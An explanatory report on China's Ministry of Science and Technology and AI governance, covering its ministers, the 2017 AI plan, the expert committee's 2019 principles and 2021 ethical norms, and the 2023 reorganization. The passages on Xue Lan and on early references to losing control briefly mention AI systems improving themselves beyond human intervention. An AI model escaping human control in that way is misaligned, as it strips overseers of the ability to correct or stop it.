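# China's Ministry of Science and Technology and the governance of AI: ministers, expert committee and ethics review

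## The ministry, its ministers and the 2017 AI plan

The Ministry of Science and Technology (科学技术部, abbreviated MOST) plans and steers state-backed research in China. It belongs to the State Council, the central government's cabinet, which the premier heads. Its current role in artificial intelligence (AI) policy dates from July 2017, when the State Council issued a national AI plan and assigned the ministry to carry it out. The ministry later set up the expert committee that wrote China's first national AI principles, and it oversees ethics review of research. A 2023 reorganization removed funding bodies and industrial functions from the ministry and made it serve a new Communist Party commission.

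Two other departments also oversee AI. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) regulates and promotes industry, including AI companies. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) writes and enforces the binding rules on online algorithms and generative AI.

The ministry's ordinary work is supporting research. A company that wants to offer a chatbot to the public has to satisfy a separate body, the cyberspace regulator. At a press conference on 29 September 2026, covered in the Beijing News (新京报) article *科技部：“十五五”时期推动科技创新与产业创新深度融合* (2026), the minister, Yin Hejun, announced a set of major national research tasks under the five-year plan for 2026 to 2030. Officials put China's spending on research and development in 2025 at more than 3.92 trillion yuan, or 2.8 per cent of GDP, including spending by companies. Yin's deputies spoke about support for young researchers, and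 about bank loans and insurance for small technology firms.

Like other Chinese ministries, the ministry has a Communist Party group, headed by the Party secretary. When different people hold the posts of secretary and minister, the secretary outranks the minister, because the Party group takes the leadership's instructions and turns them into the ministry's priorities. On 30 October 2026, for example, the group met to study the latest plenary session of the Party's Central Committee, according to *科技部党组召开会议传达学习贯彻党的二十届五中全会精神* (刘, 2026) in the newspaper Science and Technology Daily. Much of the agenda was Party discipline, but the group also told the ministry to carry out the five-year science plan and organize major research tasks. The heads of the ministry's departments also attended.

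### Three ministers

Wan Gang, minister from 2007 to 2018, was one of the few ministers from outside the Communist Party, so someone else had to lead the ministry's Party group. By November 2017 its leader was Wang Zhigang, also a vice minister, according to a footnote by Ben Murphy, translation lead at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. (The footnote gives the date as "November 2018", plainly a slip for 2017.) Murphy describes Wang as Wan's heir apparent between the Party congress of October 2017 and the change of government in March 2018. The AI plan was also issued in 2017, and by that autumn, if not earlier, Wan ranked second to Wang in the ministry, although he was the minister foreign readers saw quoted.

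On 29 June 2017, Wan said in Tianjin that China would soon release a national AI strategy extending to 2030 (Ma and Zhang, 2017, *China intending to take lead with national AI plan*). At the launch in November, he spoke about using AI in the real economy, international cooperation, and a market-oriented approach with companies in the main role.

Wang came from a state defence-electronics company. He presented the plan to the press in July 2017, and Xinhua's *AI development plan shows China's vision* (2017) reports that he called it a major step towards making China a global leader in science and technology. He explained that "new generation" in the plan's title meant AI marked by deep learning, the integration of several disciplines and collaboration between people and machines. Wang was minister from March 2018 to October 2023. His term covered most of the plan's first stage, and the ministry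 set up its governance committee during that time.

Yin Hejun became Party secretary and then, in October 2023, minister. He still held both posts on 30 October 2026, when he chaired the Party group's meeting. His recent public remarks on AI are mostly about research and industry. On 25 June 2026 he gave a talk in a lecture series that the Party's Central Propaganda Department ran with other bodies, according to the editor's note to *建设科技强国 支撑高质量发展* (人民日报, 2026), the version that People's Daily printed on 6 July. The financial site Eastmoney carried a passage from People's Daily that day in *科技部部长阴和俊：加快新能源、新材料、航空航天、低空经济等战略性新兴产业集群发展* (东方财富网, 2026). In it, Yin lists embodied AI, meaning AI that acts through robots and other machines, among the future industries that should become sources of growth, along with quantum technology, nuclear fusion and brain-computer interfaces.

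In September he called for better computing and data infrastructure and wider use of AI in research in an article for the Party journal Qiushi, according to 钛媒体's summary, *科技部部长阴和俊：推进人工智能赋能科研创新*. Two weeks later, at a press conference on 29 September, he named AI first among the frontier fields for the new national research tasks. *科技部部长阴和俊：体系化布局一批国家重大科技任务* (刘 and 操, 2026) also records a basic-research task on "intelligent scientist systems" in the ministry's own programme.

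From 31 August to 1 September 2026, Yin led the Chinese delegation to the G20 innovation ministers' meeting in the United States, chaired by Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. 东方财富网's *科技部部长阴和俊率团赴美国出席2026年二十国集团创新部长级会议* (2026) reports Yin as saying that AI brings opportunities and challenges that countries must handle together, and that China holds to a "people-centred" idea of AI used for good. He also offered Chinese help in building AI capacity in other countries, and held talks with science ministers or their representatives from countries including Britain and Argentina. The ministers at the meeting found common ground on policy principles for innovation and on raising workers' AI skills, though nothing said or agreed there binds AI developers.

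### Where the plan came from

The State Council published the New Generation AI Development Plan on 20 July 2017. The most direct evidence of who drafted it comes from a briefing that the State Council's press office, 国务院新闻办 (2017), held the next day. Li Meng, a vice minister, spoke there alongside two of the ministry's department heads. By Li's account, Xu Kuangdi and a group of other academicians proposed a major national AI programme in July 2016, and the central leadership quickly adopted the idea. The ministry, the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC, the state's economic planning agency) and the Chinese Academy of Engineering then drafted the plan. Vice Premier Liu Yandong led the work directly, and several hundred experts took part, some from companies.

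Li credited the academy with the groundwork. He was speaking for one of the three drafting bodies, but an outside account agrees with his. Elsa Kania, an analyst of Chinese defence innovation, wrote in The Diplomat's *China's AI Agenda Advances* that the central authorities approved the drafting in July 2016 and that it built on research led by Pan Yunhe of the same academy. She points to two other influences, the Go-playing program AlphaGo's victory over the champion Lee Sedol in March 2016 and a 2015 proposal by Robin Li, chief executive of the search company Baidu, for a state-funded "China Brain" programme. The ministry therefore co-wrote the plan but probably did not originate the idea.

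The ministry moved early on the part of the AI plan closest to its own work. China's science plan of August 2016 had listed 15 large research projects for 2030, but none was specifically for AI. In May 2017, two months before the AI plan came out, the ministry announced "AI 2.0" as the sixteenth project.

### The three stages

The plan sets goals for 2020, 2025 and 2030. Each stage has a technical goal and a minimum size for the AI industry, with a separate line on norms and laws. The table follows the English text in DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017).

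| Deadline | Technology | Core AI industry | Related industries | Norms and laws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | In step with advanced world levels | Over 150 billion yuan | Over 1 trillion yuan | First ethical norms, policies and regulations in some areas |
| 2025 | Major breakthroughs in basic theory; some technologies world-leading | Over 400 billion yuan | Over 5 trillion yuan | First system of laws, ethical norms and policy; capacity to assess and control AI security |
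| 2030 | World-leading; China the "primary AI innovation center" | Over 1 trillion yuan | Over 10 trillion yuan | More comprehensive laws, ethical norms and policy |

To meet each target exactly, the core industry would have to grow by about 22 per cent a year from 2020 to 2025 and by 20 per cent a year after that. Related industries would have to grow by 38 and 15 per cent a year over the same periods. The drafters evidently expected AI to spread into the rest of the economy fastest in the first half of the 2020s.

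Section V of the 2017 plan orders research on civil and criminal liability, privacy and property, and a system for tracing who is accountable for an AI system. It gives priority to safety rules for applications already close to use, such as self-driving cars and service robots. It also calls for a code of conduct for people who design AI products, and for supervision of both the design and the application of AI systems. It names employment as the near-term concern and social ethics as the long-term one.

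Section V assigns none of these tasks to a named department, although their deadlines are as firm as the industrial ones. The ministry later worked on AI principles, an area the section had left unassigned.

### Who does what

Section VI of the plan placed the ministry below a leading group for reform of the science and technology system, a high-level coordinating body that was to settle major policies, promote AI legislation and supervise the departments. The ministry was to carry out the large AI research projects with other departments. The Promotion Office, inside the ministry, was to advance the plan as a whole, and an advisory committee was to study strategic questions and assess major decisions. The State Council also ordered annual assessments and a mid-term evaluation.

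The plan funds AI work through a scheme that its drafters labelled "1+N". The "1" is a new AI megaproject for basic theory and for technologies that many applications share. The "N" stands for AI work within existing programmes: a megaproject for chips and basic software, the National Key Research and Development Plan, the grants of the National Natural Science Foundation, and others. The plan's section on resources gives no total. It refers to drawing on existing funds and leaves the dominant role in financing to the market.

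That design explains why the State Council chose the ministry. Triolo and Goodrich (2018), in *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead*, observe that the ministry was relatively small and had few companies under it. But it controlled most central government research funding at the time, and it had run the earlier 863 and 973 programmes, which produced some of the technologies behind AI. They still call its lead "nominal" and rate other bodies as equally influential, above all the NDRC, because it could hand out subsidies quickly and at its own discretion.

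In October 2017 the NDRC announced its own AI megaproject, which would fund chips, cloud services and open-source platforms, and an industry alliance that came to include over 200 companies. In December the industry ministry issued an action plan for 2018 to 2020 with concrete metrics. DigiChina's *Translation* (2018) describes it as one of several documents adding detail to the State Council's plan. The Promotion Office had to coordinate departments that had their own plans and, in the NDRC's case, more freedom to spend money.

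The office brought together 15 government departments. According to Kania, the ministry, the NDRC and the industry ministry were the leading three, and the members included two organs of the Central Military Commission and the office of the Party's commission on military-civil fusion. Triolo and Goodrich say the State Council decided in September 2017 to create the office, while Murphy and Kania say it was founded at the launch meeting in November. Both may be right, since Triolo and Goodrich also say the office was announced at that meeting.

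Murphy lists 27 members of the Strategic Advisory Committee, which Pan Yunhe chairs. Sixteen others also belong to the two national academies, and five come from Alibaba, Baidu, Tencent, the speech-recognition firm iFlytek and the chip designer Horizon Robotics. Xue Lan, a Tsinghua University professor who later chaired the governance committee, is also a member. The committee may have given little advice. Apart from the launch, Murphy found press reports of only one event that the whole committee attended, a work conference of the Promotion Office in February 2019.

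### From launch to platforms

The ministry held the launch meeting on 15 November 2017. Wang said there that the plan was entering its implementation phase, according to USITO's *China Launches Implementation of National AI Development Plan*, a notice from a trade group for American technology firms. The ministry's leaders also mentioned risks to employment, ethics and privacy. The concrete announcement was a list of four "open innovation platforms", each built around one company: Baidu for autonomous driving, Alibaba for smart cities, Tencent for medical imaging and iFlytek for voice recognition.

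The ministry picks a field, names a firm that is already strong in it, and charges that firm with building a platform others can use. The firm gains mostly status. In *China recruits Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent to AI ‘national team’*, published by the Alibaba-owned South China Morning Post, Raymond Wang, a partner at the consultancy Roland Berger, said the government's endorsement could help Baidu win over carmakers and help Tencent get access to hospital data. He also warned that it might weaken the market and make it harder for latecomers to compete. His concern has some force because all four firms also had an executive on the advisory committee.

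The idea may have come from one of the beneficiaries. In his 2015 proposal, Robin Li asked the government to support capable companies in building an open platform for basic AI resources. The Diplomat's article notes the resemblance and leaves open whether it is a coincidence.

Companies had started this work before the ministry endorsed it. Baidu had opened a deep-learning institute in 2013 and a Silicon Valley laboratory in 2014, and by the time of the announcement it was aiming to have self-driving cars on Chinese roads before the end of 2018. Tencent employed more than 50 AI researchers in China, supported by about 200 engineers, and had opened a laboratory in Seattle in May 2017. In October Alibaba had promised 15 billion US dollars over three years for research in AI and other fields. Triolo and Goodrich conclude that the state was building on private activity already well under way.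 They saw the government's own effort as aimed at basic theory and advanced semiconductors, where companies were weak. On this reading, the platforms added a label and a division of fields to existing business, and research that would not have happened otherwise is more likely to be found in the megaproject.

The day after the plan's release, Li Meng invited Google and Amazon to open research centres in China and work with Chinese firms (Zhang, 2017, *Push for AI to strengthen global links*). The plan contains a similar invitation to foreign companies.

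In 2019 the ministry applied the same method to places, with pilot zones where cities try out AI applications and policies. The plan had called for local trials whose results other regions could copy. Here too the ministry followed others, since Beijing, Shanghai, Tianjin, Wuhan and other cities had issued AI plans or policies by early 2018, and a development zone in Wuhan had promised 200 million yuan a year for talent and innovation.

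### Which targets can be checked

Two of the three deadlines have passed. Even the industry targets, which look the easiest to test, are hard to check because the passage that sets them does not define "core" or "related" industries, and a generous boundary could add trillions of yuan. In the first half of 2026 the adoption rate of AI in key applications among China's larger manufacturers reached 34.2 per cent, and generative AI had more than 700 million users, according to the Economic Daily (经济日报) article *数智浪潮重塑千行百业* (2026). These figures show that AI has spread widely, as the drafters hoped, but they do not measure the value of what the industry produces. The plan sets no measure for "world-leading" theory or a "primary" innovation centre, so any judgement of whether the 2030 goals were met will depend on who makes it.

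It is easier to check whether the timetable for norms and laws was met, because the documents are dated. The governance committee published its eight principles on 17 June 2019, before the first deadline. The State Council had also asked for laws and regulations by 2025, and the cyberspace regulator issued the binding rules on algorithms and generative AI.

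## The AI governance expert committee and its 2019 and 2021 documents

The ministry took on writing China's first ethical norms for AI, a task the 2017 plan had not assigned to anyone. It appointed seven outside experts to a new body, the National New Generation AI Governance Expert Committee (the governance committee). The committee published eight principles in June 2019 and a longer set of ethical norms in September 2021, neither of which carries a penalty for ignoring it.

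### How the committee began

Accounts of the committee's founding date differ. *China issues 8 principles for AI governance* (Liu 2019), a report for the state broadcaster CGTN, gives February 2019. DigiChina gives March, and this is the better date because its source is Xue Lan, the committee's chairman. Officials may have decided on the committee in February, but this is only a guess based on the timing of the Promotion Office's yearly work conference, held on the 15th of that month (Murphy, *Profiles of Members of China's New Generation Artificial Intelligence Strategic Advisory Committee*).

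Xue said the ministry had asked the committee to research policy recommendations on AI governance and to look for areas of international cooperation. None of the seven members came from a government department. Xue came from Tsinghua University, Li Renhan from Shanghai University, Huang Tiejun from Peking University, Gao Qiqi from East China University of Political Science and Law, and Zeng Yi from the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The other two were executives, Zhou Bowen of the online retailer JD.com and Yin Qi of Megvii, which makes facial recognition systems. The investor Kai-Fu Lee reportedly sent written suggestions to the first meeting. By May 2019 the committee had begun drafting principles, according to the minister, Wang Zhigang.

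Other groups were writing similar texts that spring. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a research institute, published its "Beijing AI Principles" on 28 May, and an industry alliance released a draft pledge on self-discipline three days later. *Lofty principles, conflicting incentives*, a paper from the Mercator Institute for China Studies (MERICS), a Berlin think tank, notes that the academy had the ministry's backing and that Zeng led its research centre on AI ethics. The committee and the people around it therefore already knew one another's drafts.

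The governance committee is separate from the older Strategic Advisory Committee, which deals with AI research projects and industry, although Xue sits on both. The National Ethics Committee is a third body, which covers all the sciences and has reported to the Central Commission since 2023.

### What standing the documents have

Both documents are expert advice that the ministry helped to publicise, but only the committee signed them. The ministry posted the 2021 norms on its website a day after their release, in *《新一代人工智能伦理规范》发布* (2021). Under Article 23, the committee is responsible for interpreting the norms and guiding their use. Article 24 allows government departments, companies, universities and others to write more detailed rules based on the norms. The committee did not name an inspector or set up a way to complain.

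The documents still have some official weight, which gives companies that depend on the ministry for grants some reason to take notice of them. Before the 2021 norms came out, MERICS called the 2019 principles the most official statement of China's approach to AI ethics to date. In October 2019 Li Meng, a vice minister, listed the committee and its principles among the ministry's steps to carry out the 2017 plan, alongside research projects and pilot zones. According to 环球网's *2019北京智源大会在京开幕 中外学术大咖共话人工智能研究前沿* (2019), he said they showed China's basic attitude to developing responsible AI.

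### Xue Lan

Xue is a public policy scholar whose research covers innovation policy, crisis management and global governance. He earned a doctorate in engineering and public policy at Carnegie Mellon University in 1991, taught at George Washington University and joined Tsinghua in 1996, according to his biography at Schwarzman College, the Tsinghua college he now heads. He also directs Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance and is a counsellor to the State Council. In July 2026 the Shanghai outlet Kankan News (看看新闻) described him in *世界人工智能大会，将给世界带来什么？* as one of the core designers of China's AI ethics norms and governance principles.

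When the principles came out in 2019, Xue talked about data privacy, machine ethics and deepfakes (Zhang, 2019, *Principles set to regulate AI research, applications*). In a television conversation in August 2026, summarised in 第一财经's *AI狂飙，如何踩住“刹车”？* (2026), he discussed the danger that AI systems might improve themselves past the point where people could intervene. He suggested technical red lines, similar to the international safety rules on nuclear proliferation. He had already signed a joint appeal in *Science* in 2024 for safety brakes on AI.

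He also wants governments and companies to work together on safety instead of trying to outmaneuver each other. He cites as a precedent the chip industry of the 1990s, when rivals such as Samsung and Intel did basic research together and then competed on products. His view fits the committee, which included company executives and relied on companies to follow its advice voluntarily.

Xue set out his ideas on international governance more fully in *人工智能全球治理的现状与机遇* (October 2026). Countries test advanced models by different methods and do not accept each other's results, so he proposes mutual recognition of safety tests as an early task for the World AI Cooperation Organization, which opened in Shanghai in July. He expected China and the United States to start their government talks with a system for notifying each other of risks from frontier models. The essay is also partisan. Xue accuses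 leading technology powers of presenting a technology blockade as governance, and he offers Xi Jinping's proposals as the answer. In November, after a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen, he gave an interview to 21世纪经济报道, published as *专访薛澜：AI治理是全球公共产品* (2026), or "Interview with Xue Lan: AI governance is a global public good".

### The eight principles of 2019

The committee addressed the principles to everyone involved in developing AI. Under the first, **harmony and friendliness**, AI should serve the common well-being of humanity, respect human rights and safeguard "societal security". MERICS warns against reading those terms as a European would, because in its view "societal security" implies putting stability and collective welfare, as the Party defines them, ahead of individual freedoms. Zeng explained the principle differently at the launch, saying that many companies took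 a human-centred approach, while China wanted to promote harmony between humans and ecology.

**Fairness and justice** covers bias in data collection, algorithm design and product development. **Inclusiveness and sharing**, the broadest of the eight principles, covers green development, regional inequality, AI education and monopolies over data and platforms. Under **respect for privacy**, people should be able to withdraw permission to use their data. **Shared responsibility** includes an accountability system for developers, users and people affected by AI, and a duty to tell people about possible risks. **Open cooperation** includes an international framework for AI governance, provided there is "full respect" for each country's own principles and practices.

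**Security and controllability** is more technical. The Chinese word 安全 means both safety and security, so the principle covers accidents as well as attacks. Developers should keep making systems more transparent, explainable, reliable and controllable. Over time, outsiders should be able to audit and supervise a system and trace what it did. If a bank's system refuses a loan, an auditor should be able to find the data and the step that led to the refusal. The committee also wanted systems that keep working under interference, and a capacity to assess and manage AI safety. But it set no tests or deadlines, and developers need only improve "gradually", so it would be hard to show that anyone had broken this principle.

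**Agile governance** concerns how to regulate a fast-changing technology. Officials should let AI develop, find and deal with risks early, and adjust their methods as they learn. They should apply the principles throughout a product's life, from design to use. At the launch, Li Renhan argued for restraint, saying that regulation should steer AI in the right direction and "leave room for exploration and growth". The cyberspace regulator later worked in much this way. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, described an example to Colville in *How China Thinks About AI Safety* (2024). The regulator released its rules on deepfakes and similar content five days before ChatGPT appeared, then started again and had separate rules on generative AI a few months later.

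The committee's most forward-looking sentence, in the same principle, is about studying and anticipating risks from more advanced AI. DigiChina's English translation of it ends with AI moving in a direction "beneficial to society". The Chinese original, published under the committee's Chinese name, 国家新一代人工智能治理专业委员会 (2019), has "humanity" (人类) instead of "society", which better fits a concern with advanced AI.

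### The 2021 norms

In 2021 the committee issued a document that turned the 2019 principles into duties for particular groups. The document begins with six basic requirements: improve human well-being, promote fairness and justice, protect privacy and security, ensure that AI is controllable and trustworthy, strengthen responsibility, and raise ethical literacy. The last, which was not a heading in the 2019 principles, includes a warning against underestimating or exaggerating ethical risks.

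Under the fourth requirement, AI must stay "always under human control". People have the right to decline an AI service, to leave an interaction with AI at any time, and to "suspend the operation of an AI system at any time".

The committee then set out 18 specific requirements for four groups.

| Group | Who belongs to it | Articles | Examples of duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Managers | Those who make AI policy and standards, allocate resources or supervise | 5–9 | Monitor risks and give early warning; do not abuse official power |
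| Developers | Researchers and makers of AI technology and products | 10–13 | Improve data quality; avoid bias; review their own work |
| Suppliers | Those who produce, operate or sell AI products and services | 14–17 | Monitor quality; explain limits to users; prepare for emergencies |
| Users | Those who buy, consume or operate AI | 18–22 | Assess products before use; avoid misuse; report faults |

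The first group includes government bodies, so the norms apply to officials as well as companies. Article 7 forbids the improper use of power to infringe people's rights. But the committee had no authority over these officials, and the article gives citizens no way to use it against a government department.

Suppose a hospital buys a system that looks for tumours in chest scans. The company that built it should have used accurate data and checked that the system works equally well for different groups of patients. The seller must state what the system can and cannot do, watch its performance, respond to complaints and have a plan for compensating losses. The hospital is a user because the norms class purchasing as use. It should evaluate the system beforehand, train its staff, use the system only for suitable purposes and report any safety flaws it finds. If it retrains the system on its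 own scans, it arguably also takes on a developer's duties. The health authority, as a manager, should watch for risks across hospitals.

If the system misses a tumour and the doctor accepts the result, the doctor, the hospital, the seller and the developer could each point to another's duty. The committee wrote that humans bear ultimate responsibility but did not specify which ones. The seller's compensation plan has no minimum amount, and the norms do not settle when the seller must pay. The 2017 plan had called for research on civil liability, but the committee did not resolve the question.

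The patient's position is also unclear. The seller must inform "users", which could mean the hospital alone. A patient may refuse an AI service, but only vulnerable and special groups have a stated claim to an alternative, and only "as needed". If a hospital has few radiologists, a refusal could mean a long wait. The committee also did not settle who decides on the right to suspend a system when a doctor wants to switch it off and the hospital's managers want to keep it running.

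### Do principles without penalties matter?

MERICS found a large gap between China's principles and its practice. It judged that other countries have such a gap too, but that China's is wider because the Party relies on AI for political control. Companies also face conflicting incentives. The government supports AI firms and is also a major customer, so a firm can sign an ethics pledge and still sell facial recognition to the police. Megvii, for example, had an executive who helped write the principles. The company set up its own ethics committee, but one foreign expert on its published list of members said he had never joined.

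Sheehan (2022), in *China's New AI Governance Initiatives Shouldn't Be Ignored*, compared three public bodies. The cyberspace regulator was writing rules for algorithms, and a think tank under the industry ministry was building tools to test and certify AI systems. The Ministry of Science and Technology had the "lightest" approach, relying on companies and researchers to supervise themselves. Sheehan thought this approach was out of step with the government's increasingly hands-on treatment of technology firms, and that the mismatch could weaken the ministry's efforts.

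Xue had a more favourable view in June 2020. He said more AI companies had issued internal policies based on the principles, although he wanted firms to do more, especially on privacy (Dou 2020, *China's AI Principles Have Met With Initial Success, National Committee's Head Says*). He was judging his own committee's work, and the timing does not always support him. Tencent's principles, the most detailed that MERICS found at any Chinese company, date from 2018, the year before the committee's. MERICS also found that few firms had turned their commitments into concrete procedures. In 2026, Xue wrote that industry self-discipline at the international level offers flexibility but lacks public accountability, an objection that also applies to his committee's documents.

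The wording only partly supports the better defence of the committee, that it supplied the vocabulary for later, binding rules, because some of that vocabulary was older than the committee. "Safe, reliable and controllable" comes from the 2017 plan and reappears in the preamble to the principles, and the capacity to assess and manage AI safety was one of the plan's goals for 2025. The committee also reused its own wording. The 2019 principles call for systems to become auditable, supervisable, traceable and trustworthy, and Article 12 of the 2021 norms repeats those four words in the same order, adding "verifiable" and "predictable".

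The cyberspace regulator's texts are more loosely connected to the committee's documents. In August 2021 it published draft rules under which companies that run recommendation algorithms would have to "give an explanation" when an algorithm infringed users' rights. This resembles the explainability principle of 2019, but explainable AI was already a common topic in Europe and the United States. The same draft told companies to spread "positive energy", a phrase found in neither committee document. The disclosure requirements are also similar, but they impose different duties for different purposes. Under the 2021 norms, suppliers should tell users that a product uses AI and what its limits are, while the regulator's later rules require visible marks on AI-generated content that might mislead the public.

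The strongest connection is in the regulator's three-year road map for algorithms. Sheehan noticed new references there to company ethics review committees and thought the ministry had probably asked for them. But the ministry had called for such committees in its own July 2021 guidelines, which covered science and technology in general. So there is fair evidence that the ministry influenced the regulator on ethics review, and weaker evidence that the governance committee did.

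### Early references to losing control

Sheehan gives the ministry more credit on the risk that people could lose control of AI. He told Colville in 2024 that, before ChatGPT, the ministry was the only part of the government that referred to AI safety in this sense, and that it did so explicitly. The cyberspace regulator treated AI mainly as a matter of managing public opinion. When Chinese officials spoke of "safety", they mostly meant political stability and acceptable content.

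The committee's documents fit his account, though neither contains the phrase "loss of control". In 2019 the committee wrote about future risks from more advanced AI, and in 2021 it wrote about keeping AI under human control and being able to stop it. The idea spread during 2023, when prominent Chinese computer scientists began warning publicly about catastrophic risks, and in 2024 the Party's leadership called for a system of AI safety supervision. Sheehan does not trace that change to the ministry, and the scientists' warnings look like a more direct cause. In his October 2026 essay, Xue repeated the committee's 2021 phrase on human control word for word to describe China's position in international talks.

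### The committee since 2021

No meeting of the committee and no new document from it is publicly recorded after September 2021, but the ministry has not announced that it dissolved the committee. Xue's undated college biography still calls him its chairman. BrainCog's *Advisory and Working Groups*, which lists Zeng's posts, has him as a member from 2019 with no end date. The page also includes a post he took up in 2024, so he still listed his membership that year or later. In 2026 Kankan News, the publishers of Xue's October essay and his November interviewers all introduced him by his Tsinghua posts without mentioning the committee. In Article 25 of the 2021 norms, the committee undertook to revise them as AI developed. ChatGPT came out 14 months later, but the 2021 text is still the only known version.

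## The 2023 reorganization and the ministry's share of AI policy since

China's leaders reorganized the Ministry of Science and Technology in March 2023, eighteen months after the governance committee it had appointed published its ethical norms. The reform plan deals with how the state directs and pays for research. It does not mention AI, but it changed the ministry's role in AI policy as a side effect.

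### What the reform set out to fix

The ministry planned research programmes and helped choose which projects received money. Caixin's *Why China Is Restructuring Its Science and Tech Ministry* (2023) puts the funds the ministry managed in 2020 at over 40 billion yuan, more than any other central department. Li Zhimin, a former education ministry official, told Caixin it was "illogical" for one body to plan, hand out money and act as "referee, athlete, and judge". The biologist Rao Yi and two co-authors made much the same complaint in *Nature* in 2004 and proposed that professional agencies run the projects instead.

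The government tried to take project management away from the ministry in 2018. According to *Reorganization of China's Science and Technology System* (Naughton, Cheung and colleagues, 2023), it gave eight agencies the job of setting guidelines, judging proposals and monitoring research. But four of the eight stayed under the ministry's direct control, and its officials apparently kept steering money to favoured projects and researchers. Naughton and colleagues infer this largely from the 2023 plan, which repeats the aim of 2018. Xiao Jie, the state councillor who presented the plan to the legislature on 7 March 2023, said the ministry would stop reviewing and managing individual projects and would instead supervise the agencies and check what the research had achieved.

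The other problem was coordination. *Governance Restructuring of China's Science and Technology System* (Qian 2023) argues that ministries under the State Council worked together too poorly to carry out national research strategies. The science ministry had no authority over departments of its own rank, so it had to bargain with them. According to a Chinese commentary that Naughton and colleagues cite, some researchers took advantage of the confusion by submitting the same project to several ministries under different names.

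Xiao justified the change by saying that China faced "containment" from abroad and had to concentrate its scientists on key technologies it could not yet make itself.

### The Central Commission

The Party created the Central Science and Technology Commission (the Central Commission) to direct science policy from above the ministries. It replaced four leading groups, which had handled national laboratories, general science policy, reform of the research system, and the long-term science plan. The 2017 plan had put the group for reform of the research system in overall charge of AI, so the ministry also got a new superior in AI policy. The premier had chaired the group for general science policy, so abolishing it moved the top level of science policy from the State Council to the Party.

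Naughton and colleagues sort the Central Commission's tasks into four functions:

- leading science work on the Party's behalf and guiding reform of the innovation system;
- deliberating on national strategies, plans and policies;
- choosing major research tasks and allocating national laboratories and other strategic resources;
- joining up military and civilian technology.

The leading groups mostly coordinated. The Central Commission makes policy and can issue regulations in its own name.

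Its membership was secret at first. Naughton and colleagues expected Xi Jinping to chair it, with Ding Xuexiang as his deputy. In June 2024 the state news agency named Ding as director, the first public disclosure of its leader, according to the South China Morning Post's *China reveals Ding Xuexiang as head of Communist Party science and technology body*. Ding is a vice premier and a member of the Politburo Standing Committee, the Party's highest decision-making group. He began his career at a materials research institute in Shanghai and later served as Xi's chief of staff. He was still director in January 2026, when he addressed a national science conference (Xinhua's *Senior Chinese official urges steady, sustained sci-tech progress*).

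In October 2026, Ding discussed AI development and governance with advisers to Tsinghua University's business school, including Tim Cook, and invited them to support the World AI Cooperation Organization (Xinhua's *Chinese vice premier discusses AI with Tsinghua SEM advisory board members*).

The reform also moved the National Ethics Committee from the State Council to the Party's Central Commission. The committee had been a coordinating body and became an academic and professional committee of experts. This brought it closer to the leadership but ended its formal role in coordinating government departments.

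Accounts differ on how the ministry serves the Central Commission. Naughton and colleagues write that the ministry hosts and staffs the commission's office, and the Asia Society's *Beijing's Tech Restructuring Signals Enhanced Competition With the United States* also places the office "within" the ministry. *The Technocracy* (2024), by MacroPolo, a think tank that studied China's economy, treats the entire ministry as the office.

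The official Chinese text of the reform plan supports MacroPolo's account. It assigns the duties of the Central Commission's office to the restructured ministry "as a whole" (整体承担), a phrase missing from CSET's English translation, *Reform Plan for Party and State Institutions* (2023). The plan set up a separate office for a new Party commission on finance but not for the one on science. The minister, Yin Hejun, also directs the Central Commission's office.

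### What left and what stayed

| What left the ministry | Where it went | Size |
|---|---|---|
| High-Tech R&D Center | National Natural Science Foundation | 13.29 billion yuan (2022) |
| 21st Century Agenda Center | National Natural Science Foundation | 5.56 billion yuan (2022) |
| Biotech Center | National Health Commission | 2.87 billion yuan (2022) |
| Rural Technology Center | Agriculture ministry | 2.24 billion yuan (2022) |
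| High-technology zones, technology markets and planning for high-tech industry | Industry ministry | 169 zones with 13.3 per cent of GDP (2020) |
| Planning of farm research | Agriculture ministry | – |
| Planning of research on health, the environment and other social needs | National Health Commission, environment ministry, NDRC and others | – |
| Programmes for foreign experts | Ministry of Human Resources and Social Security | – |

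The first four rows are the grant-managing agencies that had stayed with the ministry in 2018. Their research budgets for 2022 total 23.96 billion yuan. Almost four-fifths of that, 18.85 billion, went to the National Natural Science Foundation, which the ministry still manages, and only 5.11 billion passed to departments outside its supervision. The ministry gave up direct control of the grants, as the reform intended, but kept a supervisor's influence over most of the money. The High-Tech R&D Center matters most for AI because it ran most of the key projects in the National Key Research and Development Plan, which the 2017 plan drew on.

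Naughton and colleagues consider the zones the ministry's most serious loss. Companies in them accounted for 49 per cent of all corporate spending on research and development in 2020, and the ministry's officials had liked having local managers eager to please them. In July 2023 some accounts still described the transfer as contested. The authorities did not publish detailed terms for the industry, health and environment bodies until October. Trivium China's *MoSTly done* (2023) attributes the delay to "horse trading" between departments.

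The ministry kept eleven duties: basic research, national laboratories, the national megaprojects, the technology transfer system, links between universities and industry, regional innovation, evaluation, research integrity, international cooperation, training of scientists, and national science prizes. The reform also required it to do more strategic planning and to oversee the whole process from laboratory to product. Naughton and colleagues expected problems with this oversight, because the industry ministry now runs the zones and technology markets used in the last stages of that process.

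### Whether the ministry gained or lost power

CSET's note on the reorganization plan calls the ministry "weakened". Wang Xueying, a researcher at the Shanghai Institute for Science of Science, wrote in Asia Times that the ministry had lost its central position and that the reform "relegated" it to the Central Commission's daily office. But Wang denies that the government has marginalized the ministry, and thinks its ability to shape the research system has probably grown because it now guides other ministries on the Central Commission's behalf.

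MacroPolo goes further, arguing that Chinese coordinating bodies often fail because the departments they coordinate have equal rank and can ignore one another. A ministry that serves as the office of a commission headed by a Standing Committee member is in a stronger position, since officials elsewhere will read its documents as the leadership's wishes. Xue Lan similarly told Caixin when the plan came out that a slimmer ministry did not mean a lower priority for science.

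Naughton and colleagues accept that the reorganization brought both a higher mission and a smaller budget, and later events support this view. By December 2024 the industry ministry, the environment ministry and the Chinese Academy of Engineering had adopted guidelines that stress the Central Commission's oversight of National Key R&D projects. The transport ministry was drafting its own so that its projects would stay eligible for central funds. In 2017 the science ministry had no such influence over the NDRC and the industry ministry, which ran their own AI programmes.

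However, this new leverage belongs to the Central Commission, and the ministry can use it only as far as Ding allows. It also works through research grants, so a company that trains a chatbot with its own money is little affected by who oversees National Key R&D projects.

### Who handles AI now

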